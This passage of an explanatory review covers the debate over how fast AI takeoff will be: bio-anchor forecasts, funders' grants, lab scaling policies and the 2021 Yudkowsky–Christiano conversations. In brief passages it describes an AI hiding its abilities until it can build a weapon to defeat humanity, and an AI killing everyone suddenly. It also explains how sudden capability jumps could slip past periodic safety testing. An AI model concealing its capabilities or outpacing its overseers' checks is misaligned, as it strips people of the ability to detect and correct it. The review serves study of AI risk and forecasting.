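Yudkowsky (2021) rejected Cotra's method altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published on 1 December 2021, more than a year before Davidson's takeoff report. The essay is a dialogue with imaginary opponents, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had predicted that a supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate of the human brain's computing power, by about 2010. His hardware prediction was off by only two years, but strong AI did not arrive with the hardware.

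Yudkowsky argued that the date AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first on a graph but knew almost nothing about the other two. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake with a more elaborate calculation. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy in completely different ways, and he expected them to use computation in completely different ways too.

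He also mentioned Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fit the pattern, with a median forecast of about 2050.

His most important argument was that researchers look for methods that need less computing power and eventually find them. Someone who expects AGI to take decades should therefore expect new approaches along the way, and these do more than make the old ones a few times more efficient. With the methods of 2006, a program could not have played Go at a professional level even with 8 or 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used.

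A commenter under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gave figures for chess that support both sides. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the winner's computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the standard of 1995. But reaching the standard of 2015 required newer algorithms, because no practical amount of computing power would bring the old program up to that level.

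Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied about three weeks later. He said Yudkowsky had treated the report as a precise prediction of how and when AI would arrive, when its main use was to set a rough upper bound on the date. He argued that once developers can afford to build AI by one very expensive route, somebody will probably have built it already, by that route or a cheaper one. Cotra had already said this in her draft, though she used her numbers as a central estimate because other factors, such as shortages of data, suggested a later date.

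Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about an upper bound. He answered that the bound holds only if the compute-heavy route works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. But he couldn't consistently call the estimate both meaningless and certain to be too high. In the essay he conceded this and called his belief in earlier dates a separate opinion.

Karnofsky was less impressed by Platt's law. Past forecasts didn't fit it closely, and his own median was forty years away. He also thought Moravec had done rather well with his 1988 forecast of 2010, or 2020 allowing for error. If transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2060, that forecast was much closer than the common view that such AI was nowhere in sight.

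### Which objections are about takeoff?

Most of this exchange concerns arrival dates. Platt's law, Moravec's record and the comparison with 20 watts may be good reasons to ignore a median of 2052, but they would be equally good reasons whether takeoff was fast or slow. One of the essay's imaginary characters assumes that anyone unsure of Yudkowsky's dates should move towards Open Philanthropy's whole forecast, including a four-year doubling of world output. Yudkowsky was right to reject this, because being unsure when AI will arrive is no reason to think it will arrive gradually.

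The argument about new methods bears on takeoff. Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do all mental work would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20 per cent of it. If somebody found a method that needed 10,000 times less computation, AI could go from 20 per cent to all of it on existing hardware. A smooth trend in effective compute is a good guide to takeoff only if no single improvement is anywhere near that large.

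Yudkowsky also recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in about 2004, why he expected computers to keep improving at the same rate for decades after AI had matched people. Yudkowsky argued that machines thinking thousands of times faster could do centuries of research in a year, so there was no reason for the old trend to continue. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend on course. Yudkowsky's argument is a serious objection to any model with fixed rates of progress, and it would apply to Cotra's if anyone used her model to describe progress after AI can do research. Davidson's 2023 model largely answers this objection by letting AI change the rates, but it doesn't answer the objection about new methods, because he assumed that away.

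### What has happened to the inputs

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared the forecasts with what had happened since. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had used data from the research group Epoch to evaluate Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute for the largest training runs to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year.

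The reports' forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate. They left out longer training runs, which added somewhat to the total, but the largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. They forecast that it would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and Epoch's figure was 200 per cent.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, about programs that recognise images. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on transformative AI would be harder, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. But even the original rate is an efficiency gain of only 68 per cent a year. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks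 than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become easy. The chess figures in the 2021 discussion had fitted the same pattern.

This number makes a large difference to the arrival date. In 2020 the largest training run used about 10²³ operations, so an AI that needed 10³³ required a 10-billion-fold increase. Developers reach that in 18 years, in 2038, at 3.6-fold growth a year, and in less than 10 years, around 2030, at 10.7-fold growth. Davidson's full model also gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it.

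Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's median was too late, but not for the reason he had stressed most. No new method had replaced deep learning by 2026, and models kept improving well beyond GPT-3. His doubt, however, was about the exact GPT design and the training techniques of 2021. Developers have since added other techniques, including letting models reason at length before they answer, so his guess was never strictly tested. His other argument, that developers would either succeed soon with existing methods or find better ones before 2050, has held up well.

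The error also affects estimates of takeoff. If the gap is 10,000 and AI doesn't help, developers would need 7.2 years to cross it at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson expected, but only 3.9 years at the rate observed since. The shorter time is already close to Davidson's median of three years, which included a large speed-up from AI doing research. If AI adds a similar speed-up to the faster rate, and spending can keep rising, takeoff should be shorter than he thought. However, the gap of 10,000 is still a guess, because the better data on compute and algorithms don't measure it.

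## How did gradualist assumptions spread to funders, laboratories and safety policies?

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in about 2015 and 2016, several years before its staff wrote their forecasting reports. According to Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Holden Karnofsky argued in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. So the gradualist models that Cotra and Davidson built later can't be the reason the funder took up the subject. (Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.)

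### What the forecasts were for

Karnofsky brought the reports to a wider audience in 2021 with a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Most important century*, a summary of the series, he said the team that wrote the reports had helped convince him that humanity faces huge risks and opportunities this century. He said in an interview that the reports were difficult for a lay reader, and that nobody had explained how they fitted together.

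In the collected edition, *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky expected advanced AI to bring "explosive growth and scientific advancement" sooner than most people imagine. But he relied on Cotra's biological anchors, and so carried over her assumption of smooth progress.

Karnofsky wrote in *Where AI forecasting stands today* that machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists had reviewed the reports, and that some of them had disagreed on significant points. He also acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036.

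People still argue about whether Open Philanthropy was trying to spread its views. One participant in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who claimed some inside knowledge, said that in about 2020 the organisation expected advanced AI in roughly 30 years, with a 10 per cent chance of ruin. This participant did not think it had aimed to promote those beliefs, and said it published the reports to improve the general discussion. Another participant recalled a confidential event at which people took much earlier dates seriously but wanted to keep quiet about it, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the part about the danger. This recollection is anonymous and concerns when AI would arrive rather than how suddenly.

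### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's grants to three organisations with a part in the takeoff dispute were:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 over two years |
| AI Impacts | 2020 | $50,000 |
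| Epoch AI | from 2022 | $1,960,000, $188,558 and $6,922,565 |

Open Philanthropy's grants do not appear to have been an attempt to buy support for gradualism. It gave $14.6 million to MIRI, where the case for sudden takeoff came from. This was nearly 100 times as much as the two grants to AI Impacts, which had found the arguments for a sudden jump unconvincing. AI Impacts received both grants through MIRI. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was for work on "strategic questions", and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) records the smaller one. The smallest of the grants to Epoch, described in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations*, paid for research on the same broad questions as the funder's own reports. Epoch's data later revealed the largest error in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts.

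In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside reviewers to assess recent results from MIRI's main research programme, on the mathematics of reliable agents. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that other research had more potential to reduce risks from AI. It thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year but still gave $500,000, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment and partly to recognise MIRI's early work on giving AI the right values.

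Takeoff speed is not among the stated reasons, though two of the criticisms fit a gradual takeoff better than a sudden one. The advisers agreed that MIRI's programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also suspected that safety research works best alongside cutting-edge machine learning, with which MIRI's staff had very little experience. Research on present systems helps only if the dangerous systems are similar enough for its lessons to apply. Someone can expect that similarity without holding any view about takeoff, but it is more plausible if each generation of AI differs only modestly from the last.

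Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano, though a gradualist, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers about MIRI's work, which complicates any claim that gradualists kept money from MIRI. Open Philanthropy also counted MIRI's pessimism in its favour, because it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail.

The larger grant in 2017 followed a very positive review of MIRI's "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The reviewer was a respected machine-learning researcher, but Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall. It saw much the same pros and cons in 2019 and 2020, and a committee set the 2020 amount by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money would cover roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets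 for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for more than half of MIRI's work in the year that its employee Cotra wrote the draft that MIRI's founder would later attack.

### OpenAI's case for building early

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. OpenAI would therefore release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people and governments could adapt to each one and the company could learn from its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low.

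Altman stated this as a preference rather than a forecast. He wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that he expected the final stages to go pretty quickly even if it started slowly.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* says in a footnote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff to be slow. They thought that if AGI came sooner, developers could coordinate more easily and there would be less of a compute overhang.

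The overhang argument holds that pausing AI development can make later progress more sudden. Suppose developers stop work on AI for ten years while chip makers carry on, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. The same budget then buys 16 times as much computation. When the developers resume, they can use all of it at once and skip the weaker systems that people would otherwise have had time to study. Without the pause, they would use each improvement in hardware as it arrived.

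A reader in a forum discussion of *Planning for AGI and beyond* was puzzled by the argument that waiting would make a computing overhang worse. If AGI came very soon, the reader pointed out, developers would still be using much less computing power than they could afford, and they could then scale it up enormously, which is itself an overhang. The reader could see how waiting would make things worse if AGI depended on one or two game-changing insights, since more hardware would have accumulated by the time somebody had them. But many people who expected a gradual takeoff thought algorithms improved in small steps.

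The argument holds only if research halts or methods advance suddenly, so a gradualist who expects neither has little reason to hurry. Chips would also have to keep improving at the same rate even if nobody bought them for AI.

OpenAI's conduct was also hard to reconcile with the argument. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that Altman's later plans for chip manufacturing would add to the supply of computing power he had called a danger. Several forum readers suspected that Altman had found the argument after deciding what he wanted to do. One thought that ChatGPT had sped up the race between developers and made coordination harder as a result.

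Scott Alexander was harsher in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, comparing Altman's position to that of an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one model, then wait until people had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

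### Anthropic and the scaling laws

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published its position, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two weeks after Altman's. It begins from scaling laws, which several of the founders had worked out in 2019 before they led the effort to train GPT-3. They estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and expected the largest training runs to grow about another thousandfold in the next five years. Many of them felt that an increase of that size was large enough to reach human level at most tasks.

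Anthropic expected a fairly smooth trend in the inputs, but thought that AI's help with AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It also warned that large models show "sudden, unpredictable changes" compared with smaller ones. It would have liked the change to take centuries, but was preparing for years or decades.

Anthropic's research plan depended on a gradualist assumption. The company argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems to work with. The plan can therefore succeed only if there is a period when near-human systems exist but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and if that period is long enough for people to learn from them. Anthropic hoped to extend it by deliberately training dangerous tendencies into small, harmless models and measuring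 how those tendencies change with model size. It did not claim that this would always work, and cautioned that evidence of a very hard safety problem might come suddenly.

### Why capability thresholds need small steps

In the same document, Anthropic said it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet matching safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies list dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and decide in advance what protections each ability requires before they train a model further or release it. They test their models to see when one is close to having a listed ability.

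A safety policy that relies on periodic testing works only if abilities arrive in steps small enough for the tests to catch, though the takeoff need not be slow. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to testing for the next level of danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months in any case. OpenAI's first version called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

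At the recent growth rate of about 10.7-fold a year, effective compute doubles every three and a half months and quadruples every seven. If AI research raised growth to a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thought possible, effective compute would double about every eight weeks. Testers could probably keep up, but building the safeguards in time would be much harder, because the time between a warning and the dangerous model would shrink by the same proportion.

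A large jump, such as a new method that made training 10,000 times as efficient, could take a developer through more than 13 doublings in a single training run. Developers who had not realised how good the method was would have no reason to stop and test during the run, and the model might already be past several thresholds when they first tested it. Developers can allow for smaller surprises, such as a single ability that appears abruptly, by setting the alarm well below the dangerous level. This causes more false alarms, and nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

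These policies also assume that the company will stop when warning signs appear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Gradual progress would give such a company as much warning as before, but the company would be less committed to acting on it.

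### Influence, or the same evidence?

The people involved knew one another well, so gradualist ideas very likely spread among them. Amodei and Olah, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, later helped found Anthropic. Christiano worked at OpenAI for several years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky joined the company's board as part of the arrangement. Altman thanked both Christiano and Karnofsky for reading drafts of his 2023 statement.

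But MIRI belonged to the same network. Nate Soares, its executive director, also read Altman's draft, and Luke Muehlhauser had run MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser credited company scaling policies and similar measures to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years, and noted that early writing on AI risk had influenced many of them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, neither of whom was a gradualist, wrote much of that early work.

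The laboratories also had their own evidence. Anthropic's founders were measuring scaling laws in 2019, a year before Cotra wrote her draft, so the funder may well have learned about them from the laboratories. Altman listed several "gifts" that OpenAI had not expected when it started. One was that AGI seemed to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was working on it. Another was how far language models got by learning from human writing, which hardly anyone had predicted. Both are reasons to expect a more visible and gradual process than Yudkowsky had described in 2008, and Altman could have reached them independently of Christiano.

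Many researchers outside the dispute expected an even slower takeoff. When AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of reaching human level. Davidson expected that step to take less than a year.

### MIRI's objections

In late 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares publicly praised OpenAI for publishing a plan for making AI safe, although they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Soares's comments on Altman's draft a few months later were friendly, but he rejected its main idea. He did not believe that releasing a series of weak systems would help with the problems people have to solve on the first attempt. He expected sharp changes whether or not a company had released its earlier models gradually. He also thought that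 continuous deployment gave OpenAI a convenient excuse to keep doing the enjoyable work of making AI more powerful.

Altman had written that progress on safety and progress on capability often have to go together. Soares agreed that the two are connected but thought safety had fallen far behind. He argued that if developers stopped making AI more capable, safety researchers would still have many years of useful work to do on existing models, such as finding out how they function inside. On this view, developers don't need to keep building stronger systems to learn how to control them.

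Soares later published his comments beside the final text. Altman had reworded some passages to leave room for other views, but he left the sentences about gradual transition unchanged. He also kept his prediction that the last stages of takeoff would go quickly, which Soares had endorsed.

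## What did the 2021 MIRI conversations settle?

The MIRI conversations were a series of written chats about AI risk, held largely on Discord in September 2021. MIRI published the transcripts from that November into 2022. Yudkowsky first argued with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo asked him to respond to *Takeoff speeds*, and Yudkowsky's running comments on 14 September led to a long discussion with Christiano that night. Yudkowsky and Christiano talked again on 20, 21 and 24 September, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who often had to explain each man's position to the other. Other participants included Carl Shulman, Nate Soares, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

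Christiano was annoyed at the start because Yudkowsky had just written that the sort of person who found the essay convincing also "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's own views had done badly between 2015 and 2020, and offered to bet against him on almost anything. They ended no closer to agreeing on how takeoff would go, but they understood more exactly where they disagreed, and they eventually agreed on one bet.

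### Secrets and crowded fields

Yudkowsky came to read the essay as a claim about how well the world finds and funds good ideas. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that innovation depends on "secrets", things that somebody could discover but hardly anyone yet believes. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was describing a world without secrets, where everyone knows which research leads to AGI and how profitable each step will be. In that world, nobody can spend $1 billion on computing for the crucial method before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky had invented such a society for his fiction, where investors build vaccine factories before a pandemic because they have worked out what the vaccines would be worth.

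He did not think the real world was like that. Plenty of money went into transport at the start of the twentieth century, but hardly any of it went into anything like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He also pointed to the stock market, which was falling that week because of trouble at the Chinese property company Evergrande. He had read about the trouble several weeks before. If traders who can sell a share in seconds react late, he argued, nobody should count on companies to invest in AI early enough to make its economic effects smooth. (Christiano noted that the market had dropped only 1.5 per cent. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about that size was mostly noise and said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande.)

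Christiano did not claim that people find every good idea. He thought small teams could win by large margins in neglected fields, but not in crowded ones. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected trillions before AI took over its own development. By then, he thought, no laboratory could surprise the rest of the industry as DeepMind had surprised the hobbyists who wrote Go programs. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

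They argued at length about how big a surprise Go had been. Christiano measured progress in Elo points, which rate playing strength from wins and losses. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points better than the best program of 2012, so Go programs had made 16 years of progress in five and were 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. After some allowance for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, Christiano settled on about ten years, up from the five or six he had estimated that morning. Ten years is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, and Christiano accepted that the jump was a lot bigger than he had said. He still thought it showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a neglected field.

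Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use to train AI, was a better example for Yudkowsky's side. Christiano believed it was charging about ten times what the chips would cost if it had no lead over competitors. Yudkowsky asked how that could happen in an efficient world. Christiano answered that the market had been too small for rivals to bother with, and he predicted that the markup would shrink and that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet the year before and lost. He lost it again by a wide margin over the next few years, as Nvidia became one of the main winners of the AI boom. A company can evidently keep a large lead for years even when its rivals have strong reasons to catch up. But Nvidia sells to all the leading developers, so it has not given any one of them a similar lead.

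Near the end, Christiano said the whole question might depend on whether AI that automates AI research is a "weird application" or something that everybody will try. If it is an obvious target, his argument about crowded fields applies to it. Several leading laboratories have since made automating AI research a public goal, which fits his expectation better than Yudkowsky's picture of a strange prototype developed outside the mainstream. But Yudkowsky had also allowed that the first route to AGI might lie in an area where dozens of companies were already competing, although he thought that was less typical of how technology develops.

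### Is there a threshold?

Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers at improving AI when it was about as fast as they were. Suppose people double the ability of AI systems every year, while AI working alone is slower but catching up. When AI catches up, it also takes about a year to double its ability, and the next doublings take six months, then three, and so on. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

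This is gradual only at first. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, all the doublings after a one-year doubling fit into the next year, until some physical limit stops them. Christiano called this version, in which AI replaces researchers before it has much effect on the physical economy, the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. He thought it more likely that people and AI systems would work better together than either would alone.

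Yudkowsky did not accept the set-up. He did not know how anyone could measure the speed of AI progress in a way that mattered, or what to put on the vertical axis. He also asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as natural selection.

Cotra framed the question in a way that both Christiano and Yudkowsky could use, by asking how long a given AI system would take to improve itself to superintelligence if people left it to work alone. For present systems the answer might be "never". Christiano thought the answer would change from "never" to an extremely long time, which would then fall by about half each year. Yudkowsky expected it to go from "never" to a fairly short time.

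On Christiano's assumption, a system that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, so it would finish long before anyone could build the faster one. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier, which it must do to finish first. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's estimates of the time from subhuman to superhuman AI ranged from two hours to a couple of years, and that the upper end was roughly what Christiano believed.

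They then tried to say what would have to change before AI reached that stage. Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality". He expected larger networks and some changes to the training to improve its successors smoothly until they could improve themselves. Yudkowsky expected this to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. To find out what Yudkowsky counted as big, Christiano listed possible changes to a network's design, and Yudkowsky said which ones qualified. By his answers, researchers were already making big changes more than once a year, usually for small gains. Counting big changes would therefore not show who was right, so the two moved on to the size of the gain.

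Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea improved results more than quadrupling computing power would. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had been a bigger improvement than that. Christiano looked up the original 2017 paper and found that the transformer had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100 for English-to-German translation and 10 for English-to-French. He was surprised and accepted this as evidence against his view, but still predicted that such gains would shrink. He said the world would be very far from the one he expected if teams of 10 or 20 people were still finding hundredfold improvements as transformative AI approached.

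Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's. This was probably the clearest disagreement in the exchange, because researchers could measure such gains years before a takeoff. He foresaw that the gains might be hard to measure in practice, because a developer of very expensive models has little reason to publish a comparison of new and old methods. Christiano saw a further difficulty, which is that a new method may do something the old one could not do at any affordable size, leaving no way to say how much computation it saved.

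### What do ships have to do with algorithms?

Bensinger was puzzled that gradualists drew conclusions about AI from ships and bridges. He imagined two universes, only one of which contains an undiscovered algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that needs little compute. He saw no reason to expect ship sizes to grow more smoothly in one than in the other.

Shulman answered that in the history of technology, including computer science, useful ideas have mostly come in pieces small enough to average out when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected AI to speed up progress in both hardware and software, and thought this could produce wild acceleration by itself. He called a huge algorithmic leap at exactly the same moment a "separate, additional miracle", so anyone who predicts both has to multiply the probabilities.

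Shulman's reply explains why the historical record is relevant, but the record gives only a starting estimate. As Bensinger said, what people know about human intelligence or can see in a language model might outweigh that estimate. Yudkowsky was more dismissive and compared the method to watching early humans and asking how often past adaptations had let a species live at a wider range of temperatures.

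Cotra thought the two sides disagreed about how far AI had progressed along the path that aircraft had taken. In her account, Christiano believed that AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet in 2012, and that developers were now doing the long work of making a feeble prototype useful, as engineers did with aircraft after 1903. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent of that flight was still to come. The Wright brothers example was consistent with both views, so it could not settle the disagreement.

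### Would economic growth give a warning?

Yudkowsky's central forecast was that the world economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He expected regulation and reluctance to stop weaker AI from changing much. He said that a car that can drive itself in 99 per cent of situations is almost worthless unless someone is allowed to build new cities around such cars, which in practice nobody is.

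Christiano and Cotra replied that rapid growth would begin outside housing and medicine, in industries such as semiconductors, solar panels, robots and data centres, where firms mostly sell to other firms and need fewer permissions. Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its own chips. Christiano thought that hardware and software together would make up 10 to 20 per cent of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

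Yudkowsky made a partial concession. He still thought growth in general was beside the point, but he said that a rise of only 10 per cent in world output would look like part of a foom if it happened because the production of computing power had quadrupled. The distinction is useful because a warning of this kind could be obvious in chip makers' accounts but hardly visible in world output.

In a later discussion Bensinger explained why Yudkowsky gave Christiano's four-year doubling much less than a 30 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky confirmed the explanation. Several things have to go right:

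- AI powerful enough to double world output has to be possible before AI ends the world.
- That AI must not lead to superintelligence in under four years.
- Superintelligence must not arrive within those years by some other route.
- Researchers have to choose to develop the AI.
- Firms have to use it widely.
- Governments have to let them.

The six are not independent, since an AI that could double output would give firms and governments strong reasons to use it. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all six would be only 12 per cent. Shulman's argument against a sudden leap also makes the other side's forecast look unlikely by breaking it into parts, and those parts are not independent either, because an algorithmic breakthrough could start the feedback.

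Christiano agreed that human choices could make takeoff sudden. If people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are not allowed to, and one day change their minds, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely. Economic growth could also understate an AI's abilities if the AI hides them, as Yudkowsky had warned. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would let it defeat humanity. If it hides its abilities for a year, the economy will grow more slowly that year than the AI could have made it grow.

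### Can anyone pick the right trend in advance?

Christiano said he would extrapolate trends on almost any question, because he thought this had worked far better than other ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky did not deny that many graphs continue as expected, but he again objected that people choose the graph after the event. He could not remember anyone in AI predicting in 2014 or 2015 that a program would soon beat professional Go players, and then a world champion a year later.

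Christiano replied that an earlier research paper had made AlphaGo quite easy to predict. Yudkowsky asked whether he had said so at the time, and Christiano did not produce a prediction. Yudkowsky hadn't made one either, and he had not disagreed with the expert forecasters who gave AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky also thought benchmark scores could stay smooth because people would find ways to keep a published score on trend even if it no longer measured anything important. This explanation makes benchmarks weaker evidence for Christiano, but it also removes one of the few ways Yudkowsky could have shown that he was right.

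### The search for a bet

Christiano was willing to bet on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries or the income from any AI product. Yudkowsky had three difficulties with this.

Yudkowsky and Christiano would both have looked up what good forecasters thought about most questions for the next few years. Yudkowsky's most confident predictions were about the final stage, when there would be no time left to collect on a bet. He expected surprises but didn't know where they would come, and said he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go in particular would break its trend. Cotra suggested betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would rise faster than expected. Yudkowsky was tempted but worried that he and Christiano would estimate the number from the same past data and arrive at the same answer.

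Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed, for example, the prospects of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead within two. Christiano objected that someone who thinks anything might happen should be a little surprised each time the boring thing happens.

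He was right about that. If one forecaster gives steady growth a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent, then seeing steady growth should triple the odds in favour of the first forecaster's view. A vague forecast can lose to a narrow one in this way, but only if both people state their probabilities, and Yudkowsky mostly would not. Christiano also argued that if the two views predicted the same things for everything before the end, neither man could claim a better record so far.

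They came close with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy had sustained growth of 7 per cent a year. He assumed that Yudkowsky would say over 90 per cent. But Yudkowsky was confident only that the growth would not happen. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 per cent if the end was far off and 40 per cent if it was within five years. Christiano then said that an early proof would not surprise him much.

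The bet they did make came from Yudkowsky's most general prediction. He expected AI to take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to beating every human at it. It had already taken less time in Go than in chess. Christiano offered to forecast how long AI would take to go from a typical high-school student's level in mathematics to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

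As usually reported, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent for gold. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so the bet could do little to settle their argument. Yudkowsky gave it a 16 per cent chance and Christiano 8, so success should double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Failure would have raised the odds in favour of Christiano's by only about 10 per cent. The bet also tested when AI would reach a certain level, not how suddenly, so Yudkowsky could win even if progress was smooth but faster than Christiano expected.

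### What each side conceded

Yudkowsky said that the years from 2015 to 2020 had been even further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted, and he counted this as his own mistake. He also admitted that he knew little about the period before takeoff. Christiano conceded that AlphaFold 2, like the transformer, was evidence against his view, though he thought many more examples supported it.

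They were more successful at naming events that would make each of them think he was living in the other's world:

| Event | Whose view it would favour |
|---|---|
| A developer spends more than $50 billion on a single AI project | Christiano's, slightly |
| Such a project costs $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 |
| Fairly good programmers ordinarily earn $20 million a year | Christiano's |
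| DeepMind matches the best machine translation with a tenth of the computation | Yudkowsky's |
| AI can fully replace programmers, but investment in improving it stays small | Yudkowsky's |
| AI can run a factory that builds factories, but hardly affects the economy | Yudkowsky's |

Yudkowsky proposed the first three, and Christiano accepted or proposed the others. Yudkowsky warned that his view did not rule out the large sums, only that Christiano's view predicted them more strongly.

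Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were both trying hard to avoid "reference class tennis" but not entirely succeeding. He observed in Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky kept returning to nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano preferred computers, ships and chess programs. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that such comparisons contradict one another and that people should reason directly about how self-improvement works. Alexander had some sympathy with this but thought that, if so, Yudkowsky should stop bringing up chimpanzees.

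### Disagreements about alignment

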